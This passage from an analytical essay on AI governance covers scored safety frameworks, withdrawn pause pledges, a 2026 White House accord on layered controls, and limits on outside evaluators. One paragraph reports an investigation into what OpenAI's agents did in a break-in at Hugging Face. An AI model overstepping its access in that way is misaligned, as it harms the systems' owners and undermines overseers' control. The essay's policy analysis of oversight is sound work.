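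These marks are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that adopted its rivals' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so companies near the bottom can't easily argue that nobody knows how to do better. Many frameworks also leave the important decisions open, using phrases such as "may consider" instead of promising to pause development.

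Stelling and colleagues belong to SaferAI, which helped write the third-ranked framework, by the Emirati company G42. They scored only the frameworks' wording, and a company may ignore its own framework. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. In hacking tests, Grok 4 exceeded limits in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published a month after the model, did not contain those limits.

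The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

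As Axios points out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute has long campaigned for strict measures, and several reviewers share its fears. One indicator credits companies for endorsing the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company's grade depends partly on whether it agrees with its graders. This matters much less for the finding that companies weakened their promises, because anyone can compare the old and new versions.

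| Study | What the researchers scored | Range | What the scores cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping eight promises | 13.3% to 83.3% | Unpublished work, and what companies would have done anyway |
| Stelling and colleagues | The wording of 12 safety frameworks | 8% to 34% | Whether companies follow the wording |
| Future of Life Institute | Policies, research, tests and incidents at nine companies | F to C+ | Whether companies' own reports are true |

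### Two promises withdrawn

In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, in which the company's software helped the US military analyse drone footage. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been decisive. In 2022, while the principles were still in force, it accepted a share of the successor contract.

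Google removed the promise on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained that the world had become more complex and that countries were competing to lead in AI. They thought that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles instead promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

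These are reasons for working with armed forces, which the old principles already allowed in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. They do not explain why Google had to drop its ban on weapons. The new wording is also harder to apply, because an employee could see that a missile guidance system broke the old rule but would need legal advice to tell whether it breaks the new one.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of the policy, effective from 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

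According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason is a collective action problem, because the danger depends on what all frontier developers do and a company that slows down alone falls behind. The argument is serious, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. One change by 2026 was that its models were much more capable, so keeping the promise was more likely to require a sacrifice.

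Anthropic's old pledge was not quite unconditional, though people usually call it that. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has some advantages. It provides for a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, and outsiders can easily see whether a report has appeared. Even without the old pledge, Anthropic has postponed training its next model. But outsiders who want to rely on the policy have to keep track of its revisions. Anthropic lists three further versions between April and May 2026.

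Both companies cited competition when they withdrew their promises, but such promises are supposed to hold up under competition. A company could make its next promise more durable by committing to give a year's public notice before weakening it. Customers, employees and legislators would then have time to respond before the change took effect.

### A one-page accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

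1. Internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including a check that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that somebody fixes the problems.

In a year, a researcher could easily check whether each company has a board committee and an outside auditor. Judging whether the controls are "robust" will be much harder, because the accord contains no measure of robustness. It also does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings.

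After the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that the next ones be precise, suited to each company's role and publicly verifiable. The accord mostly does not follow this advice. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same text as OpenAI, and no company has to report publicly on what it has done. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which does not make it enforceable.

The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If legislators do so, the six large companies that signed will find it awkward to argue that the steps are impossible.

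### What outside evaluators may publish

The accord's third layer overlaps with Amodei's earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Three days later, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

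Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek the right to approve the full text. The fear of leaks is reasonable, but the details of how a company trains a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of whether the model is safe.

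That summer, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the non-profit groups METR and Redwood Research investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted some nonpublic information from their report. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but they also admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

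On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are considerably better than the control that Reuters described. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but points out that they still fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

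One condition restricts what Apollo may publish. Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo's team that somebody switched off an alarm for a week in October. Apollo may not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, perhaps from the alarm's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that it declined and how this limits the conclusions, so readers would learn that something is missing but not what it is.

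The evaluations would not be reliable even if evaluators were completely free to publish. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says that evaluators learn little from their results about behaviour outside the settings they tested. The work also needs funding, and in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University asks who will provide it and what the evaluators' business model will be. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter with minimum conditions, including control over findings and protection from retaliation, but without a law each company decides whether to accept them.

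### Vague words, ethics-washing and capture

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt criticizes ethical frameworks in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) by comparing AI development with medicine, whose ethics also rest on a few broad principles. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health, while a developer's employer and users may want different things. Medicine also has a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, and authorities that can end a doctor's career. AI development has little of this, so people can agree on a principle like "fairness" without agreeing on what it requires developers to do.

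The evidence largely supports Mittelstadt. In the ACM experiment, a code without an institution behind it had no visible effect. The frontier developers' commitments have the same weakness. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that each company alone defines safety, judges whether it has met its own definition and revises the commitment. But Mittelstadt, whose title includes the word "alone", does not claim that principles are useless to people who go on to build the institutions.

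A harsher charge is ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to avoid legal regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge as a member of the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. He had worked on a list of red lines, including autonomous weapons and social scoring, and complained that the group had softened "non-negotiable" prohibitions into "critical concerns". Companies and their supporters far outnumbered ethicists in the group.

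Later events partly contradict him. Two years later the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which turned several of the group's concerns into law and banned some forms of social scoring, though it left out military uses. The guidelines did not prevent legislation, and its drafters drew on them. In the United States, by contrast, companies have made two sets of promises to the White House, three years apart, and Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. That fits the charge but does not prove it, since Congress might have failed to act even without the promises.

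Regulatory capture is almost the opposite accusation, that large firms want rules because their rivals cannot afford them. If an annual outside audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 20% at a start-up with $10 million, enough to close it. The French company Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, made a related complaint to Axios. It argued that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights, and that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe.

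The start-up's problem is fairly easy to solve by limiting the main duties to large developers. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models in force since January 2026, does this by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Mistral's problem is harder because a company that has published its models' weights cannot monitor every user. A rule requiring monitoring would favour competitors that keep their weights private, even if unintentionally.

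Large companies have not consistently behaved as this theory predicts either. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill, which the governor vetoed. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, then told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. A company may well prefer no law but, if one is unavoidable, favor a law that hurts its rivals more. The best way to find out what it prefers is to compare its general statements with its position on particular bills.

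### Ethical texts that people can check

BS 8611, the British guide that took up the EPSRC principles, is one of three texts that go further than a list of values. It applies a method that engineers already use for physical dangers. Engineers list a robot's ethical hazards, such as deception or loss of trust, estimate the risk, choose a way to reduce it and decide how to verify that it worked. For a companion robot, one hazard is that it makes users feel guilty for leaving. The maker could remove every phrase that expresses loneliness, then have testers say goodnight 100 times and record the robot's replies. But BS 8611 is only guidance, so makers are not required to do this analysis.

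IEEE 7001, a standard published in 2022, deals with transparency in autonomous systems. It gives a scale from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, the steps run roughly as follows:

- **Level 1:** the maker provides clear written information about what the system does.
- **Level 2:** users can practise with interactive training material.
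- **Level 3:** the system explains its most recent action when a user asks.
- **Level 4:** it can also explain what it would do in a situation the user describes.
- **Level 5:** it explains itself continuously and adapts to what the user needs to know.

Two inspectors could probably agree on which of the standard's levels a robot meets, though they could hardly agree on whether it is "transparent". The standard does not set the level a robot needs, so a buyer or regulator has to specify it. Until one does, using the standard is voluntary.

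The UNESCO Recommendation of 2021 is addressed to governments rather than developers. UNESCO has since produced two tools for applying it. The first helps a government assess whether its laws, institutions and skills are ready for AI, and dozens of countries have used it. The second is an ethical impact assessment that a public body can carry out before it buys a system. An auditor could check whether a health ministry did this before ordering lifting robots, but UNESCO has no power to punish a ministry that did not.

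### Following transparency to a penalty

The lifting robot in the care home shows what it takes to turn transparency from a value into a rule with consequences.

| Step | What it looks like for the lifting robot |
|---|---|
| Value | People should be able to find out why a machine did something to them |
| Duty | The maker must build in a way for patients and staff to ask the robot about its last movement |
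| Measure | The robot must reach level 3 for users under IEEE 7001 |
| Test | An inspector stages 200 lifts, asks about each one and compares the answers with the robot's recordings. At least 190 must match |
| Penalty | The maker may not sell the robot until it passes, and pays a fine if it has altered the recordings |

Most of the documents that Jobin and colleagues collected state only a value or a loosely worded duty. The 2023 White House commitments included a duty to report publicly on a model's capabilities and limitations but no way to measure compliance, so Wang and colleagues had to devise their own. IEEE 7001 provides a measure that makes testing possible, but it sets no penalty for failing.

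SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues observe that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may even reward vagueness, because "we may consider pausing" is much harder to violate than a promise to pause at a stated threshold. Legislators could remove this incentive by specifying what a framework must contain, including thresholds that outsiders can measure.

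The size of the fine also matters. A $1 million fine is less than 18 hours of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest to which the main duties apply. For larger companies, the bad publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. By comparison, the EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.
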